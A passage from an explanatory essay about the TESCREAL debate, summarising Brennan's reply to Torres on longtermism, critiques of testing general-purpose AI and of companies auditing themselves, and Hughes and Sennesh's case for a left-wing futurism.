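Brennan also answers the charge that longtermists would sacrifice living people for imaginary future ones. Most people who worry about AI expect it within decades, so they are worried about people alive today. Brennan concludes that they disagree with Torres mainly about facts, such as how dangerous AI is compared with climate change. The two sides can agree on policy, since Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research.

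Two of the criticisms do not depend on the acronym. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, highlights the first, which is the paper's objection to systems with "undefined" uses. Engineers can test a translation program by checking its translations, but nobody can list every test for a machine that is supposed to do anything. The second is about power, because under the White House accord the companies that profit from the technology monitor it themselves and bring in their own auditors, while people outside those companies have no vote.

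James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who appear on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), reject the TESCREAL label as conspiracy thinking but accept that these philosophies have flaws. They want a left-wing futurism that would use the same technologies to free people from hardship. Their aim is similar to Last's, who wanted the global brain to belong to everyone.
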